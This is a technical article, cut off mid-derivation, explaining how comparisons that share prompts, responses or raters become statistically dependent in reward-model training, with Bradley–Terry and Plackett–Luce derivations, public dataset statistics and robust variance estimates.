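# Dependence among comparisons that share prompts, responses or raters in reward model training

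## How reward models are fitted to comparisons, and what independence means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response to it and outputs a single number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers of large language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's judgements of its output. Because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, developers train the reward model on a limited number of them and then use it to score as many new responses as the training needs.

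Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the standard procedure into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good responses written by people. They then train the reward model on comparisons, because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. Instead of this last stage, developers can sample several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. With either method, errors in the reward can lead to errors in the responses users read.

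The comparisons come from either choices between two responses or rankings of several. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked them to pick the better one. Their published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. To collect comparisons faster, the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, showed each labeler between K = 4 and K = 9 responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). These labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

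A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Replacing the ranking with its pairs (the pairwise split) lets a developer use one loss for both rankings and pairwise comparisons. It also inflates the count, because one labeler's ordering of nine responses adds 36 rows to the training set.

### From single comparisons to a loss

The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B), it sets

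P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The higher-reward response is preferred with probability 0.73 when the gap is 1 and 0.88 when the gap is 2. The lower-reward response still wins some of the time, as it must in any model of labelers who disagree in a quarter of cases.

To fit the network, developers look for the parameters under which the labels they collected are as probable as possible. In comparison i, the network gives one reward to the response that won and another to the response that lost, and the probability of that label is

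pᵢ = σ(reward of winner − reward of loser).

For a dataset of N comparisons, the derivation multiplies these probabilities:

P(all N labels) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum, and division by N gives an average:

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N).

This negative log-likelihood is the Bradley–Terry loss. If the network gave a label probability 0.88, that label adds 0.13 to the sum, whereas the opposite label would have added 2.13.

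The derivation uses independence when it multiplies the probabilities of the individual labels. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of all N labels equals the chance of label 1, times the chance of label 2 given label 1, times the chance of label 3 given labels 1 and 2, and so on. The derivation leaves out this conditioning on earlier labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, and warns that practice often violates the assumptions on its list. Strictly speaking, independence is an assumption about the likelihood of the dataset, not the formula for a pair, so the product can be wrong even if every comparison follows Bradley–Terry exactly.

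The loss depends on rewards only through their differences. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a comparison directly informs only the gap between its two responses. Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a linear function of features that the network extracts, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The textbook standard errors for logistic regression assume that the rows of data, here the comparisons, are independent, so they can be wrong when comparisons are related.

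### Rankings as repeated choice

The Plackett–Luce model assigns a probability to a whole ranking without cutting it into pairs. It treats the rater as someone who picks the best of all K responses, sets it aside, picks the best of the remainder, and continues until one response is left. At each stage, a response's chance of selection is proportional to exp(reward). If y₁ stands first, y₂ second and so on, with rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_K, the probability of the ranking is

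P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K) = ∏ exp(rⱼ) / (exp(rⱼ) + exp(rⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)),

where the product runs over the choices j = 1 to K−1. With three responses whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the best one comes first with probability 0.67, the middle one then beats the worst with probability 0.73, and the correct order has probability 0.49.

When K = 2, the rater makes a single choice, and the formula reduces to exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), the Bradley–Terry probability. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) state the K-wise model for prompts and responses and compare training on it with training on the pairwise split.

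Fang and colleagues describe a second way to arrive at the same probabilities. Each response has a perceived value, equal to its reward plus an independent random draw from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). Sorting the responses by perceived value gives an order that follows Plackett–Luce exactly. In this description, each response gets one draw of noise per ranking, and that draw affects all K−1 pairs that include the response.

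### Independence given the rewards

Multiplying the probabilities requires the comparisons to be independent given the rewards. This means that someone who knows the true rewards can't predict the outcome of one comparison any better by learning the outcome of another.

The assumption is that comparisons are independent given the rewards, so they can still be correlated when the rewards are unknown. If response A is excellent, it will tend to beat both B and C, so an observer who does not know A's reward should take a win over B as evidence that A will also beat C. Reward models rely on this kind of inference to learn, and it is consistent with the assumption. The assumption fails only if an observer who knew all three rewards would still change their forecast for A against C after seeing A beat B.

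Suppose responses A, B and C have equal rewards, so each pairwise comparison is a coin toss. If one rater compares A with B, another compares A with C, and each forms a fresh impression of the responses, A wins both comparisons with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If one rater instead ranks all three, each response is equally likely to come first, so A beats both of the others with probability 1/3. Each pair taken alone is still a coin toss, as under the Bradley–Terry model, but a win over B now raises the probability of a win over C from 1/2 to 2/3. A appears in two comparisons in both cases, but in the ranking those comparisons also share one rater's impression of A at one moment. Sharing a response therefore doesn't make the likelihood wrong unless the comparisons also share noise, which can come from a single ranking, a rater's lasting preferences or a prompt that several people misread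 in the same way.

Statisticians used this distinction long before language models. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) treats outcomes as independent when a different person makes each comparison, but considers independence doubtful when one person makes several. Her main example is a survey of 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities in pairs. Students with good Spanish tended to prefer Barcelona. In a model that includes such traits, this preference is estimated at 0.83, on a scale where London, the most popular choice, is about 1.0 above Stockholm, the least popular. A student's preference affects all five of their comparisons involving Barcelona. A standard fit without those traits still treats the roughly 4,450 answers from these students as independent observations.

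Saying that "the data are independent" therefore means little until someone specifies the unit. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) assumes independent data points, where each data point is a context with a complete ranking. Rankings by different people on different prompts may well satisfy that assumption. It does not cover the 36 pairs within one ranking of nine responses, which cannot be independent because ranking A above B and B above C already places A above C.

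Two other conditions are easy to confuse with independence between comparisons. The first, which Fang and colleagues note is also part of the usual analysis, is that the choice of which items to compare does not depend on their rewards. A dataset can meet this condition and still have correlated labels. The second is "positive–negative conditional independence", which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) define in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* It holds when the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from two separate draws. This describes the two responses within a single comparison, not whether one comparison's outcome predicts another's.

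### Overconfident probabilities and overconfident error bars

People use "overconfident" for two different faults in a reward model. Its probabilities may be too close to 0 or 1, as when it gives each response in a group a 95% chance of winning but they win 75% of the time. Or the error bars may be too narrow, as when a developer reports held-out accuracy of 72% plus or minus 1 point, but a fresh round of prompts and raters would typically shift the figure by 3 points.

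*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for attaching uncertainty to rewards, scores predicted probabilities and error bars separately. The researchers score the probabilities by sorting predictions into bins and measuring the gap between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency of wins. Each reward model also supplies an upper and a lower limit for every reward, which translate into limits on the probability of a win. The researchers score these error bars by measuring how far the observed frequencies fall outside the probability limits. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

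Accuracy is a poor measure of the first fault, because it counts predictions of 0.99 and 0.6 as equally correct when the favoured response wins. Thies and colleagues checked the calibration of reward models (the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) on a popular benchmark and found that calibration correlates strongly, though not perfectly, with accuracy.

Dependence among labels most directly affects the error bars. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimizing the expected Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true preference probabilities whenever a Bradley–Terry model can represent them. The expected loss is an average over comparisons, and correlation among the terms of an average does not change its expectation. So if each comparison taken alone follows the model, correlation does not change the target of training, but it does change how far an estimate from a finite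 dataset is likely to be from that target. A formula that assumes N independent comparisons will usually understate this error.

A reward model can predict extreme probabilities even when its comparisons are independent. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the winner's and loser's scores widens, and never reaches zero. A network flexible enough to fit each training label separately can therefore keep widening the gaps until its predictions are close to certain. Independent matches can produce the same problem in sport. Cattelan observes that the standard model estimates infinite strength for a player who has won every match on record.

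In small samples, dependence among comparisons may contribute to overconfident probabilities. Correlated labels hold less information than the same number of independent labels, and a flexible network trained on less information can fit noise more easily. Measuring how much dependence contributes requires examining a particular training run.

### Correlated labels and repeated text

When the InstructGPT team split its rankings into pairs and shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* attributes this to the strong correlation among comparisons within each labeling task. A footnote offers another mechanism. After shuffling, each of the K responses to a prompt can take part in K−1 separate gradient updates (small adjustments to the network's parameters). Since the model tends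 to overfit after one pass over the data, repeating text within a pass also causes overfitting.

Either problem can occur without the other. If a developer takes nine responses to a prompt and sends each of the 36 pairs to a different rater, who judges it afresh, the labels are independent given the rewards. But each response appears in eight pairs, so after the pairs are shuffled, the network trains on the same text up to eight times. If instead one rater who favors long answers compares two new responses on each of a thousand prompts, no text repeats, but the rater's preference for length affects all thousand labels. Those labels therefore provide less information about what people in general prefer than labels from a thousand raters would.

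The two problems need different fixes. Changing the order in which the network processes the pairs can reduce the repeated updates, but it cannot add information to labels that all reflect one person's taste. Using more raters would make the labels less dependent on each other but would not reduce the repetition. The InstructGPT data had both problems, because each group of up to 36 pairs came from one labeler's ranking and each response in it appeared up to eight times. Either problem would be expected to cause overfitting on the shuffled pairs.

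## How shared prompts, responses and raters make comparisons dependent

Which comparisons share noise depends on where the noise comes from. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) model each rater as adding a personal error to the true reward of each response, then picking the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, response A beats response B with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model similarly, with independent Gumbel noise on each response, and treats the rows of the dataset as independent, so that independence assumption is still in ordinary use.

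A single error term hides how long each error lasts and which judgements share it. It is more useful to split the error into four parts:

judged value = r + e + t + p + q

Here r is the modelled reward, meaning the score from the best network that training could find. The other terms are

- e, the rater's momentary impression of the response, which may depend on tiredness or on a sentence they skimmed;
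- t, the rater's lasting tastes, such as a liking for long answers;
- p, the effect of how the rater reads the prompt;
- q, the unrepresented quality, meaning any real merit or fault of the response that the network cannot express in its score.

Every rater may notice an arithmetic slip that the network cannot detect, so the last term, q, isn't rater error. But the loss compares the labels with r alone, so q becomes part of the noise along with everything else.

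The rater prefers A to B when A has the higher judged value, that is, when

[r(A) − r(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)] + [t(A) − t(B)] + [p(A) − p(B)] + [q(A) − q(B)] > 0.

### What cancels in a comparison

The formula has no term for a rater's general harshness or a prompt's difficulty. Suppose a harsh rater takes two points off every response, and a hard prompt lowers every score by another three. A and B both lose five points, so neither the difference between them nor the label changes.

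Cattelan makes the same point about the Vienna survey of universities. The model can include whether a student knows Spanish, because that favours Barcelona, but it can't include the student's age by itself, because age adds the same amount to every university's score. Two students may give the same answer in every comparison even if one likes all six universities and the other dislikes them all.

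Two comparisons that share a rater or a prompt are therefore dependent only if what they share favours one response over another.

This cancellation requires one rater to judge both responses by the same standard. If one person scores A and another scores B, the gap between the scores includes the difference in their harshness. An AI judge's standard may also drift from one call to the next. To build the *UltraFeedback* dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score four responses to a prompt in a single call, partly to keep the standard consistent. They also had it give each response an overall score in a separate call. Reward models trained with the two kinds of score did about equally well on three sets of human preferences, but on a fourth set the joint scores gave 65.2% accuracy and the separate ones 62.0%. The researchers offer inconsistent standards as one possible explanation.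 However, the joint scores also covered four aspects of each response instead of one overall impression, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

Cancellation also applies only to effects that add. A prompt that makes raters guess, or a rater who pays little attention, changes the size of the noise instead. Suppose the better response leads by 1 in each of two comparisons. An attentive rater has half the usual noise, so the lead counts as 2 and the better response wins with probability 0.88. A distracted rater chooses at random. If the same rater makes both comparisons and is equally likely to be either kind, the better response wins both 51% of the time, compared with 48% if the outcomes were independent. This dependence is fairly weak, but it arises even though neither kind of rater is biased.

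Position effects also remain when two responses are compared, because they help only the response in the favoured position. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* data (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. If all raters favour the second response equally, this bias shifts every probability without making the comparisons dependent. If some raters favour it more than others, the bias makes comparisons by the same rater dependent. The raters may not have had a position bias, because stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Consistent with this, the second response also scored higher more often (39.3% against 33.9%) when the dataset's raters gave each response its own helpfulness score.

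### Momentary impressions and the three-response ranking

The momentary impression e is the shortest-lived of the four terms. Asking people the same question twice gives a sense of its size. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, ten participants repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. A rater who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time on each occasion would agree with themselves at this rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The figure is rough because it comes from 75 judgements by ten people, and some of the changes may have been moves to "about the same". Consistency was low where the original preference was slight, as one would expect if momentary impressions decide close comparisons.

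When a rater compares the same two responses again on another day, each response's e takes a new value. Within a single ranking, a response's e stays the same in every pair that includes it.

In the previous section's example, where one rater ranks three equally good responses, A beats both of the others with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4. To turn this into a correlation, write each win for A as 1 and each loss as 0. Each outcome then has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4. The covariance is the probability of winning both minus the product of the means, 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Dividing by the variance gives

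correlation = (1/12) / (1/4) = 1/3.

Three comparisons with two possible winners each make eight patterns. A ranking can produce only six of them.

| A against B | B against C | A against C | Ranking | Probability in one ranking | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | B wins | A wins | A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| A wins | C wins | A wins | A, C, B | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| B wins | B wins | A wins | B, A, C | 1/6 | 1/8 |
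| B wins | B wins | C wins | B, C, A | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| A wins | C wins | C wins | C, A, B | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| B wins | C wins | C wins | C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| A wins | B wins | C wins | none (cycle) | 0 | 1/8 |
| B wins | C wins | A wins | none (cycle) | 0 | 1/8 |

The last two rows are cycles, in which each response beats one of the others and loses to the third. The pairwise loss treats the three labels as if cycles could occur, and when the three responses have equal rewards, it gives the two cycles a quarter of the total probability.

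The sign of the correlation depends on the role of the shared response. "A beats B" and "A beats C" have correlation +1/3, because a good impression of A makes both more likely. "A beats B" and "B beats C" occur together with probability 1/6 and have correlation −1/3, because a good impression of B makes the first less likely and the second more likely.

These results hold for noise of any shape, as long as each response gets an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, because all six orders are then equally likely. Gumbel noise matters for a different reason, which Sun and colleagues raise in a remark. The error gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If all three gaps are logistic, they cannot also be independent, because the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Independent Gumbel noise on each response makes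 every gap logistic and makes gaps that share a response correlated. It therefore gives Bradley–Terry probabilities for all three pairs in a ranking, but the pairs are dependent.

The dependence is weaker when the responses differ clearly in quality. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the correlation between the best response's two wins is 0.15 with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, compared with 0.33 when the rewards are equal. Both outcomes are more certain, so the shared impression of the best response is less likely to change them.

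In longer rankings, most pairs of comparisons don't share a response. In a ranking of nine responses, each comparison shares a response with 14 others and with none of the remaining 21. If e were the only noise and the rewards were known, the result of A against B would give no information about the result of C against D.

The same rater judging the same three responses can also produce more or less dependent data, depending on whether they rank the responses or compare them in separate pairs. A rater who sees each pair on its own screen may assess response A afresh each time, or may find it terse beside a long answer and thorough beside a short one. Cattelan reviews models that allow for this by giving each pair its own error, or by letting the impression of an item vary with the item beside it. Under such models, a single rater can produce cycles, and the outcomes are less dependent on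 one another than in a ranking.

### Lasting tastes and readings of the prompt

A rater's tastes carry over from one prompt to the next. In the models that Cattelan reviews, each rater has a personal effect for each item, which works well when every rater compares the same six universities. In reward model data, a response rarely appears under more than one prompt, so tastes have to carry over through features that many responses share, such as length, tone or formatting.

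Take length. Let w stand for how much more than the average rater this person likes each extra hundred words. Their taste then adds

w × (length of A − length of B)

to the comparison. Across two comparisons by the same rater, the covariance of these contributions is

variance of w among raters × length gap in the first × length gap in the second.

A rater's taste for longer responses does not link two comparisons if the responses in either one have equal length. If both length gaps are large, the link is strong. It is positive when the longer response comes first in both pairs and negative when it comes first in only one. The order is only a recording convention, and the rater will tend to choose the longer response in both pairs regardless of it.

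An experiment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) illustrates how much the gap matters. The researchers had an AI judge choose whichever response better fitted a given set of values, such as traditional or secular ones, and then fine-tuned language models on its choices. When the candidate responses were independent samples, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on those values at close to the chance rate. When the researchers had a model write deliberately different candidates, the win rates rose to around 70–90%. The judge applied the same values in both conditions, but the independent samples differed little on them. The experiment measured how well models learn the values, not the correlation between labels. By the formula above, though, contrasting responses should also increase the correlation between one human rater's judgements if that rater has strong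 values.

Raters can share tastes if the same company recruited and trained them. In Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one vendor's raters labelled the general, science and coding comparisons and mostly expressed clear preferences, while another vendor's raters labelled the multilingual comparisons and hedged more often. The researchers suspect a difference in training but note that the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. A habit of giving strong grades favours neither response, so it has no effect if the developer records only which response won. But if the loss weights each pair by the strength of the preference, as one of the losses in *HelpSteer2-Preference* does, comparisons from the vendor whose raters give stronger grades count for more.

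Quality control can also make labels dependent. In *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, two annotators label each prompt without seeing each other's work. When they disagree too much, they discuss the case until they reach a consensus based on the written guidelines. The two labels recorded after that discussion no longer reflect separate judgements.

A rater's interpretation of a prompt doesn't last as long as a taste, but it affects how that rater judges every response to the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for "a short summary", and one rater expects a single sentence while another expects a paragraph. The first rater will tend to prefer the shorter response both when comparing A with B and when comparing C with D, even though these pairs have no response in common. In a ranking of nine responses, the interpretation p can therefore make comparisons dependent where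 e does not. If the wording misleads most raters in the same way, comparisons by different raters also become dependent.

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scores all four responses to a prompt in a single call, based on one interpretation of the prompt. This removes the noise that would come from using four different standards, but if the interpretation is wrong, the same error can affect all six pairs formed from those responses.

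### Quality that the model cannot represent

The terms e and t are specific to the rater, and so is p unless many people misread a prompt in the same way. Collecting each label from a different person on a different day should therefore remove most of the dependence these terms create, but not the dependence created by q, which is specific to the response.

Suppose the network gives A and B the same reward, but one of them contains a subtle error that lowers its true quality by 1. The network has no way to tell which, so it predicts 0.5. Two raters who have never met compare the responses. If the error is in B, each of them prefers A with probability 0.73, and if it is in A, with probability 0.27. Averaged over the two cases, both prefer A with probability

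(0.73² + 0.27²) / 2 = 0.30,

where independence would give 0.25. The correlation between their choices is 0.21. Someone who knew where the error was would find no correlation at all, because each rater's remaining noise is private.

The correlation that arises while A's reward is still unknown helps training, but this one doesn't, because no setting of this network's parameters expresses q. The model's error bars depend on whether the labels are independent given the best rewards the model can produce. Labels can be dependent given those rewards even when they are independent given the true ones. A large network may memorize part of q for the responses in its training data, but that doesn't help it score a new response.

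The same dependence arises in contests between animals, which have no judges. Cattelan describes models that predict an animal's strength from measured traits such as size. Two contests involving the same animal are still correlated, because the animal also has qualities that nobody measured. In her model, each animal's unmeasured quality has variance s² and each contest adds independent noise with variance 1. If two contests share one animal, listed first in both or second in both, their performance gaps have correlation s² / (2s² + 1). If the same two animals meet twice, listed in the same order, the correlation is 2s² / (2s² + 1). With s² = 0.5, the correlations are 0.25 and 0.5. By analogy, unmeasured response quality correlates two raters' judgments more strongly when they judge the same pair of responses than when their pairs share only one response.

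The classical Bradley–Terry model avoids q by giving every competitor a free parameter that absorbs all of its quality. Sun and colleagues point to a public arena where people made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models. Each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average, so its parameter is easy to estimate. In a typical reward model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons, and the network has to predict rewards from features of the text. If one rater judges each pair in such a dataset, q makes that pair's label noisier but doesn't link it to any other label. q makes labels dependent once developers reuse responses or collect several votes on a pair.

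### How much sharing real datasets contain

Public datasets differ greatly in what they reuse. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons, each between two responses to a prompt and judged by three to five raters. More than 6,400 people took part, making roughly 20 to 30 judgements each on average, so individual raters' lasting tastes are unlikely to dominate the dataset. Raters see one pair at a time, so their impression of a response does not carry over between comparisons as it can in a ranking, but the votes on a pair still share q.

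The researchers then keep the three votes that agree best, average them into one label and drop the pair if even those three are far apart. This replaces several linked votes with one row, but it also makes the raters look more reliable than they were. In HelpSteer2-Preference, which used similar rules, weighted kappa (a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.489 for the raw votes and 0.878 after filtering. The higher figure is poor evidence that the raters had little noise to share, because the remaining votes were selected for agreeing.

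MultiPref reuses both prompts and raters. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the dataset, reports 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts, or about two per prompt. Two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair, and 227 people made all the judgements, an average of about 184 each. Entering the four votes on a pair as four rows would repeat the same q(A) − q(B) in each row. In their variance-aware work, Fang and colleagues instead enter the fraction of raters who preferred A as a single soft label. This records the disagreement without the repetition, though different rows can still share a prompt or raters.

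*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has 15 responses to each of 50 prompts and 25 ratings of each response, for a total of 18,750 ratings of 750 texts. This is an excellent way to learn how opinions of those texts vary. As training data for a reward model, though, the ratings would provide much less information than 18,750 independent ratings, because if the model can't detect a fault in a response, that would affect all 25 ratings of it.

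Other datasets reuse responses in several pairs. The preference data in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) contain 5,386 pairs on 2,243 prompts, with 5,329 distinct rejected responses but only 2,357 accepted ones. For most prompts, one accepted response is paired with two or three rejected ones. An expert wrote the accepted response in 91.0% of pairs. If the reward model fails to capture something that makes an accepted response good, it will underrate that response in every pair where it appears.

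In Community Alignment, the dataset that accompanies *Cultivating Pluralism*, people chose the best of four responses 233,319 times. Splitting each choice into three pairs, one for each response the winner beat, would give 699,957 rows. The three rows from one choice are dependent, because if all four responses are equally good, a given response beats the other three with probability 1/4, whereas three independent coin tosses would give 1/8. The choices come from 3,603 people, with a median of 67 each, and 2,582 of the prompts have answers from at least ten people. That overlap lets researchers separate one rater's opinion of a response from the opinion of most raters, which is impossible when each prompt has only one rater.

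Older datasets relied on fewer raters. According to *Cultivating Pluralism*, Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, released in 2022, have 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, an average of almost 1,500 each. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data when its researchers were deciding which crowdworkers to keep. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's demonstrations and comparisons came from about 40 contractors. Some newer projects also use small teams. *Cheems* employed 29 annotators, who each made about 40 three-way comparisons a day.

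Comparisons in the helpful-harmless data also share text. A crowdworker chats with the model and chooses between two possible replies at each turn, and the chosen reply becomes part of the prompt for the next comparison. A conversation typically yields about four comparisons. The general merit of an earlier reply adds equally to both new candidates' scores, so it cancels. The crowdworker's tastes and their idea of what the conversation is about carry over from turn to turn and do not cancel.

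When an AI judges the responses, there can be just one rater. UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts with four responses each and 340,025 pairs. Comparing every pair of responses to each prompt would give 383,802 pairs; tied scores probably account for much of the difference. Each response appears in 2.7 pairs on average, and GPT-4 supplied every score. The Nectar dataset, also from 2023, likewise relied on GPT-4, as Wang and colleagues note in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They add that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. When GPT-4 is the only rater, this preference affects the whole dataset because no other rater offsets it.

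| Dataset | Source of figures | Comparisons | Responses judged together | Judgements per comparison | Raters | Judgements per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Wang and colleagues | 40,476 | 2 | 3–5 | over 6,400 | about 20–30 (mean) |
| Community Alignment | *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | 233,319 | 4 | 1 | 3,603 | 67 (median) |
| MultiPref | *ResponseRank* | 10,461 | 2 | 4 | 227 | about 184 (mean) |
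| Helpful-harmless | *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | 169,352 | 2 | 1 | 115 | about 1,470 (mean) |
| UltraFeedback | Cui and colleagues | 340,025 | 4 | 1 | 1 (GPT-4) | all |

These counts show which comparisons could share noise, but the size of that noise can only be estimated from the judgements themselves. Estimating the noise that comes from raters' lasting tastes also requires knowing who made each judgement. Community Alignment and the smaller PRISM dataset, which has 1,500 raters and a median of 19 comparisons per rater, identify the rater for each comparison. The helpful-harmless data do not, so a developer who trains on them cannot tell which labels came from the same person, even knowing that a few people supplied most of them.

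## How many independent comparisons a ranking is worth

Dependence within a ranking is easier to handle than dependence between one rater's judgements of different prompts, because the dataset usually shows which pairs came from the same prompt. The Plackett–Luce model also fixes the size of that dependence, so we can calculate how much information a ranking holds. A ranking of nine responses enters the training set as 36 rows, but it is worth about 11 independent comparisons if the responses are equally good and share no noise beyond the rater's momentary impressions.

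### Why the split finds the right rewards

Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that response A stands above response B in a ranking of nine is σ(r(A) − r(B)), whatever the other seven responses are. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) relies on this property and calls it internal consistency. In the Gumbel description of the model, removing the other seven responses would not change the noise on A and B, so their order would stay the same.

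Each pair therefore has the correct Bradley–Terry probability, and its loss has the right minimum. Let d be the gap between A and B that the network predicts, and let P be the true probability that A wins. When A wins, the slope of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). When B wins, it is σ(d). The expected slope is

−P × (1 − σ(d)) + (1 − P) × σ(d) = σ(d) − P,

which is zero when the predicted gap equals the true one. Since correlation between pairs does not change the expected loss, the total over all 36 pairs is also flat at the true rewards, and because each pair's loss curves upward, the flat point is a minimum.

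Statisticians call this kind of objective a composite likelihood. Varin, Reid and Firth (2011), in *An Overview of Composite Likelihood Methods*, describe building one by multiplying the correct probabilities of small pieces of the data, whether or not the pieces are independent. Researchers have used it for extreme rainfall across the United States and for headache diaries that patients filled in four times a day, where the full likelihood required too much computation.

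Han and Xu also show that minimizing the pairwise loss makes each response's expected rank, averaged over the rankings that contain it, equal to its average observed rank. The average rank is a sensible target, and dependence within a ranking does not bias it. Their result applies when every item has its own free reward. For rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate from splitting rankings into pairs also converges, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rankings. Their bound does not improve with the number of pairs in each ranking.

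These guarantees apply when the developer keeps all the pairs. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) explains that keeping only some of them can move the minimum. To avoid this, a split that pairs a response with one lower-ranked response must pair that response with every lower-ranked response and weight those pairs equally. The full split meets this condition, as does pairing the winner of a four-way choice with each of the three losers.

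Pairing only the best response with the worst overstates the difference between their rewards. In the earlier example of three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, raters are e³, or about 20, times as likely to rank them in the correct order as in exactly the reverse order. A Bradley–Terry fit to the best-and-worst pairs therefore puts the outer two responses 3 apart instead of 2. More data would make the developer more certain of this estimate without correcting it.

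The guarantees also assume that the rankings follow Plackett–Luce. If they don't, the fit converges to the rewards whose predicted pair probabilities are closest overall to the true ones. Fitting with the full Plackett–Luce loss may then give different rewards.

### The naive and the robust variance

What goes wrong with the split is its stated precision. To see how, suppose that a single number θ in the reward model is unknown, such as the reward for each extra hundred words. The developer has rankings for n prompts and adds up the pair losses within each prompt. Two quantities determine how precisely the data fix θ:

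- H is the expected curvature of one prompt's loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as θ changes. A sharply curved loss pins θ down well.
- J is the variance of one prompt's gradient at the true θ, meaning how much the slope varies by chance from one ranking to another.

At the true θ, the expected gradient is zero, but the average gradient over n actual prompts is some small number g with variance J/n. The fitted θ lies where the slope is zero. Since the slope changes by H for every unit of θ, the fitted value misses the true one by about −g/H. Its variance is therefore J/(nH²). With many parameters, H and J become matrices and the formula becomes

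robust variance = H⁻¹JH⁻¹ / n.

J is the chance variation in the slope, and the H⁻¹ on each side converts it into variation in θ. This arrangement gives the sandwich estimate its name.

If the pairs are independent and the model is correct, J equals H. One H cancels and leaves

naive variance = H⁻¹ / n,

which is what ordinary logistic regression software reports. *Adjusted composite likelihood for robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (2021) uses the same two names, and describes the naive variance as the one that comes from trusting the composite likelihood as if it were genuine. Strictly, full independence is more than the naive formula needs. As *Note on information bias and efficiency of composite likelihood* (2016) points out, J equals H whenever the gradients of the separate pieces are uncorrelated. Pairs in a ranking that share a response fail even this weaker condition.

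Dependence leaves H unchanged for the same reason that it leaves the expected loss unchanged. It changes only J. For a single parameter, the design effect (the true variance divided by the naive one) is J/H.

Varin and colleagues estimate both H and J from the data. For H, they average the curvature over prompts. For J, they add up the gradients of each prompt's pairs at the fitted parameters, square the total, and average these squares over prompts. A developer who instead squares each pair's gradient before adding gets another estimate of H, and so the naive variance again, because this leaves out the covariances between pairs. Varin and colleagues' method needs many more prompts than parameters, so error bars for neural reward models require other methods.

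### Rankings of equally good responses

When all K responses to a prompt are equally good, H and J have simple exact values. Suppose each response has a feature x, such as its length, and the reward includes a term θx. The true θ is zero, and the question is how precisely one ranking can estimate it. Only differences in reward matter, so x can be measured from its average over the K responses, which makes the x's sum to zero. It can also be scaled so that their squares sum to 1.

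**Curvature.** At θ = 0, each response in a pair wins with probability 1/2, and the loss for responses j and k has curvature

1/2 × 1/2 × (xⱼ − x_k)² = (xⱼ − x_k)²/4.

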